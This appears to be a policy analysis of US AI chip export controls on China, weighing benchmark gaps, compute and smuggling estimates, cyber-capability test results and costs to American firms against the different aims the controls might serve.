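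More licence requirements do not amount to a strategy, however, because how much computing power China gets depends on how officials decide the applications. The view that Washington has no settled objective better explains those decisions over the past two years. The government licensed ByteDance to buy 100,000 H200s, then required a licence before a Malaysian data centre could rent it 760. Approving the sale conflicts with seeking the largest lead, and restricting the rental conflicts with seeking market share. American officials would find it harder to inspect the chips in China than those in Malaysia, which weakens the argument that the two decisions are consistent because approved sales can be watched more closely than rentals.

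The first large set of decisions under the new rule will be a better test. Data centres with big Chinese customers need licences by February 17, five weeks after the trade truce is due to expire. If officials refuse most of these licences even after a trade deal, the tightening will look like a policy that can survive a change in relations with China. If they approve ByteDance's cluster as part of a deal, the rule will have given Washington another concession to offer in trade talks.

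## How each aim defines success

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, the flagship of the American developer Anthropic until June, and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Whether K3 counts against the chip controls depends on their aim, since each aim has its own measure of success.

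| Aim | What would count as success | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed margin | China stays a set distance behind | The distance in chips, and roughly in models |
| The largest possible lead | The gap is wider than it would have been without controls | The gap, but not the part the controls caused |
| Denial of military uses | China's forces are weaker than they would have been | Some purchases, but not capability |
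| Control of the most powerful AI | The largest clusters and best models stay in American and allied hands | Where most chips are, but not who rents them |
| Market share and dependence | The world, including China, keeps using American technology | Sales, and some figures on use |

### The gap between models

When analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American AI in months, they usually mean the age of the American model that the best Chinese model matches. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American level, which can only be forecast. The backward-looking gap is also imprecise, because developers release models only every few weeks or months and scores rarely match exactly. The result therefore depends on which American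 model the analyst picks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most careful public method. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task then depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = σ(capability − difficulty)

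On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high.

That difference can look large or small depending on how hard the task is. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance, a gap of 43 percentage points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 97% of the time, it gives GPT-5.5 a 99.8% chance, a gap of under three points. CAISI's results show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 scored 97% and 100% on a mathematics competition, but 44% and 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

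Percentage gaps are a poor guide to how far behind China is. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a lag of many months if the tests have become easy for both countries' models.

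The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and has tracked the lag since 2023. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats the government's method on a newer Chinese model. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports results on hacking ability from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran 70 narrow tests on models whose weights anyone can download.

| Comparison | Lag behind the best American models | Source |
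|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | Clark |

DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because the centre committed to its tests before it had any results. Some of those tests had also never been public, so no developer could have trained on them.

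None of these lags covers Kimi K3's general ability. The company Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind only two American models, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By December, Artificial Analysis's latest index had no Chinese model in its top ten, according to 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article on why American models have pulled ahead again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47.

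Part of that change came from a revision of the index. In late October Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new tests are closer to the work that matters now. UK AISI had similarly found that the gap in hacking grew on longer tasks. A lag of about half a year fairly summarizes the 2026 evidence on ordinary tests, but it probably understates the gap on long, difficult work.

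### Shares of the world's computing power

China's share of the world's computing power depends on whether one counts the chips located in China, those that Chinese companies own or those that they can use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, largely from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of that count.

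ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the fullest estimate of the computing power Chinese companies can use. It measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the 8-bit processing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Source of computing power | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
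| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached nearly the same total, starting from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own count of verified Chinese systems as a minimum.

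Rented chips are the largest item and the hardest to check. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and may not know. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers and got no figures. It based its estimate on the sum of known projects, multiplied to allow for undiscovered ones. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia equal about 82,000 H100s, or 8% of the rented total, so most of that total lies in projects that are smaller or less well documented.

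Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their leading models in leased data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. This makes ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs look misplaced. ChinaTalk cited delays in sending data over long distances, but these matter little if all the chips for a run are in one building.

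### How researchers count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the number of chips at each point and combined the results.

At the supply end, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in court cases and press investigations to have gone missing or left for China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. For example, if investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at a rate of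 10%. Epoch AI's middle assumption was 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion.

For its buyer-side estimate, the group multiplied the number of known dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The median was about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the supply-side estimate. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated the flow in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips. As a separate check, China's trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

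The estimates show that smuggling was large, since even the low end exceeds the processing power of all the H20s Nvidia sold to China before the April 2025 restriction. But the range is too wide to tell whether enforcement improved from year to year.

### Military capability

The public cannot observe whether the controls have weakened China's armed forces, so researchers count purchases of restricted chips instead. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million. Such a count can prove that buyers are getting around a ban, but a low count may mean either that the ban works or that buyers have learned to hide their purchases.

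Tests of hacking ability come closer to measuring military value. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary commands on the target, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times.

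These results bear on how much a delay matters to a military. Newer models were clearly much better at hacking than older ones, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers call the results preliminary. No comparable public test exists for translation or logistics.

### Independence and adoption

The share of Chinese-made chips in China's market is a bad measure of independence, though it is easy to track. If Nvidia sold nothing to China next year, that share would rise even if Huawei made no more chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips already provide half the computing power inside the country, but some of their silicon is foreign. Huawei used shell companies to get about two million pieces of silicon from TSMC, according to congressional testimony that The Cipher Brief cites.

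A better measure of China's independence is what it could make if foreign supplies stopped. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. By this measure, China is far from independent and moving further away from it.

Measures of adoption also conflict. Chinese open models account for nearly 30% of worldwide open-source AI use, according to the Asia Society reply to Triolo. Yet China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China therefore does well on use but poorly on revenue, as one would expect when companies give their models away.

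### What the controls cost American companies

The standard study of these costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva), which the New York Fed published in April 2024. It compared American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American suppliers. The affected companies' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They dropped Chinese customers, including some that Washington had not restricted, and the study found no sign that they found replacements at home or in friendly countries.

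The study's design is strong because it uses a comparison group, but share prices reflect what investors feared at the time. The study also covers controls on named customers, so it applies more directly to the Entity List than to the limits on AI chips. Triolo argues that the controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment, relying on this study and a November 2024 CSIS study that warned of lost market share.

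Nvidia's later figures give little support to that fear, at least for Nvidia itself. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between early 2025 and October 2026, even as its sales to China shrank. The finding that affected companies raised research spending faster than others is also some evidence against the fear. Equipment makers are more exposed than Nvidia because Chinese factories buy much of what they sell, and the AI boom has not replaced those customers to the same degree.

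### Kimi K3 by each measure

Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell chips that the US does not allow in China, according to OODA Loop's summary of an account from people familiar with the matter. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot trained the model in Thailand, where Chinese access to the chips might have been legal. The Next Web adds that Moonshot had access to 20,000 older Nvidia chips through Alibaba, and that Kratsios also accused the company, without giving evidence, of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers.

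For someone who wants the largest possible lead, K3 looks like a failure of the controls, since a Chinese company came close to the best American models less than four years after the first controls. A defender can reply that K3 would have come sooner, or been better, if Moonshot could have bought chips freely. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Zhang added that this forced Moonshot to concentrate on research and efficiency, a remark that critics of the controls can also quote.

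K3 is more damaging to the aim of keeping frontier AI in American and allied hands. But if the reports are right, it shows a gap in the rules rather than an error in the theory that frontier models need American chips. Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips to prepare its next model. Because the November rule covers large rentals, the quality and timing of that model will test the theory better than K3 did.

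An official concerned only with military use could call K3 irrelevant until the Chinese armed forces benefit from it. The hacking tests make that position harder to defend, because K3 trails the American models but is the most capable hacking model anyone can download.

Judged by market share, the results are mixed. Nvidia supplied the chips, which suits officials who want Chinese developers to depend on American hardware. But the American delivery company DoorDash has moved some of its simpler work to Kimi models, which takes business from American developers. A bigger problem for the dependence argument is LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese internet company Meituan says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) quotes Triolo as saying this would have been "inconceivable in October 2022".

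### Nvidia's lost sales by each measure

Before the April 2025 restriction, Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought the Chinese market was worth $50 billion. At the same price for processing power, that would buy the equivalent of about 610,000 H100s, more than a fifth of the total computing power ChinaTalk estimates China can use today.

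| Aim | How the lost sales look |
|---|---|
| A fixed margin | A needless loss if China can get equal chips elsewhere, and otherwise the price of the margin |
| The largest possible lead | A success, because each unsold chip is computing power that China lacks |
| Denial of military uses | Mostly beside the point, unless the buyers' models reach the armed forces |
| Control of the most powerful AI | A success only if the buyers do not rent the same chips abroad |
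| Market share and dependence | A failure, because customers and revenue go to Chinese suppliers |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies the last measure in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*. The Institute for Progress doubts that American sales would take much business from Chinese chipmakers.

What the lost sales in China show depends on who caused them. The controls caused the losses in 2025, when Washington blocked Nvidia's H20. Beijing caused most of the losses in 2026 by letting in far fewer H200s than Washington had licensed, though these can also be attributed to the controls if the controls are blamed for Beijing's distrust.

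### The missing comparison

Two of these aims, the largest possible lead and the denial of military uses, define success by comparison with a world without controls, which nobody can observe. No government or research group has published a full estimate of what Chinese AI would have looked like without the controls. Analysts have used four substitutes for such an estimate.

One way to judge the controls is to compare the gap between US and Chinese AI models over time. Stanford found a gap of between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and 2.7% in 2026. This narrowing may not count against the controls, because the tests became easier for all models in those years and Epoch AI finds no comparable collapse when the gap is measured in months.

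No country resembles China but faced no controls, so there is no close comparison for judging their effect, and the nearest candidates are of little help. The French developer Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, yet its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, while an Alibaba model had scored about 139 the month before. Chips are evidently not enough without money and engineers, but we still can't tell from this what Alibaba would have done with more chips.

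A third approach is to calculate the expected lag from the gap in computing power. Suppose American developers have six times the computing power of Chinese ones, which roughly fits ChinaTalk's total. If training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months and both sides use equally good methods, China should be 16 to 26 months behind. The measured lag is 6 to 8 months. The calculation overstates the expected lag because followers can copy published methods and learn from the leaders' models, and because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. It still suggests that a large advantage in chips has produced a smaller lead in models than the theory predicted.

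Finally, they consider what Chinese developers say about computing shortages. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that the controls limited Chinese laboratories' computing power and that "they talk about it all the time." Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, had to cap new daily subscriptions to its coding service at 20% of their previous number because its servers could not meet demand. Rationing is better evidence than complaints because it costs the company money. But American developers also run short of chips when demand jumps, so even rationing doesn't measure how much of the shortage the controls caused.

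### When to measure

The result of an assessment can depend on its date. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A stockpile equal to 10% of one year's sales therefore equals 4% of the next year's and 1.6% of the year after that. Chinese companies trained their 2024 models partly on chips they had bought legally in 2023, so those models were weak evidence of how well the stricter October 2023 rules worked.

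The drawbacks take longer to appear. A Chinese toolmaker that wins its first domestic orders because of the controls may need ten years to threaten an American competitor. Someone judging the controls after three years may see the shortage before it has its full effect, after six years may see it at its worst for China, and after fifteen may mainly see the new competitors. James Sanders of CNAS, who supports the controls, told The Cipher Brief that China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually.

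### Choosing the measure afterwards

With so many measures and dates to choose from, supporters and critics can each wait for the results and then pick the measure that suits them. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, changed her measure within a month. When BIS widened the controls on December 2, 2024, she said the action would impair China's ability to make advanced technology on its own. Later that month she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." She said the United States would win by innovating faster, and that federal investment at home mattered more for this than export controls.

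The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can slow a rival without expecting to stop it, but they imply different tests of success. The controls fail the first test if Chinese factories keep improving. Chinese progress hardly matters to the second as long as American progress is faster, so the controls could have no effect and still not count as a failure.

Lutnick's "fourth best" chips and Sacks's 80% share of world computing power were at least measures that critics could check. CAISI's practice of setting its tests in advance would suit policy too. BIS could announce today which measure it will use in two years and what result would lead it to tighten or drop a rule. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2028 already provides one test that neither side can change later.

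### The best case for each side

The case for the controls is strongest on the quantity of computing power. The United States has about seven times as much as China, and Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. SMIC's most advanced process is 40% to 50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips, according to the Asia Society reply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Some of that difference arises because American companies can raise much more money, but the manufacturing problems are hard to explain without the controls on equipment. The case is weaker on results, because computing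 power is only a means to better models, and Chinese models are still only months behind. Rented and smuggled chips also make up about half of what Chinese companies can use.

Critics have their strongest evidence on the direction of Chinese industry and the leverage Washington has left. Nvidia once held nearly the whole Chinese market and now holds a shrinking share, and Chinese developers have begun to train large models without American chips. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, even as total investment in chips dipped. Triolo points out that Washington also knows less about what happens inside advanced Chinese factories, because American engineers had to leave them. Beijing had wanted all this since 2014, but commercial companies now have their own reasons to help. The critics' case rests on a forecast, because Chinese factories still cannot supply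 their own market, let alone compete abroad.

The two cases can both be right, since one concerns how much computing power China has this decade and the other concerns who will supply it in the next. Martijn Rasser, an early defender of the 2022 controls, partly accepts this. He told The Cipher Brief that the controls buy time and that "the question is what we do with that time." By that standard, even completely effective chip controls would not prove that the policy had succeeded, because success would depend on what American laboratories, factories and armed forces did with the years they gained.
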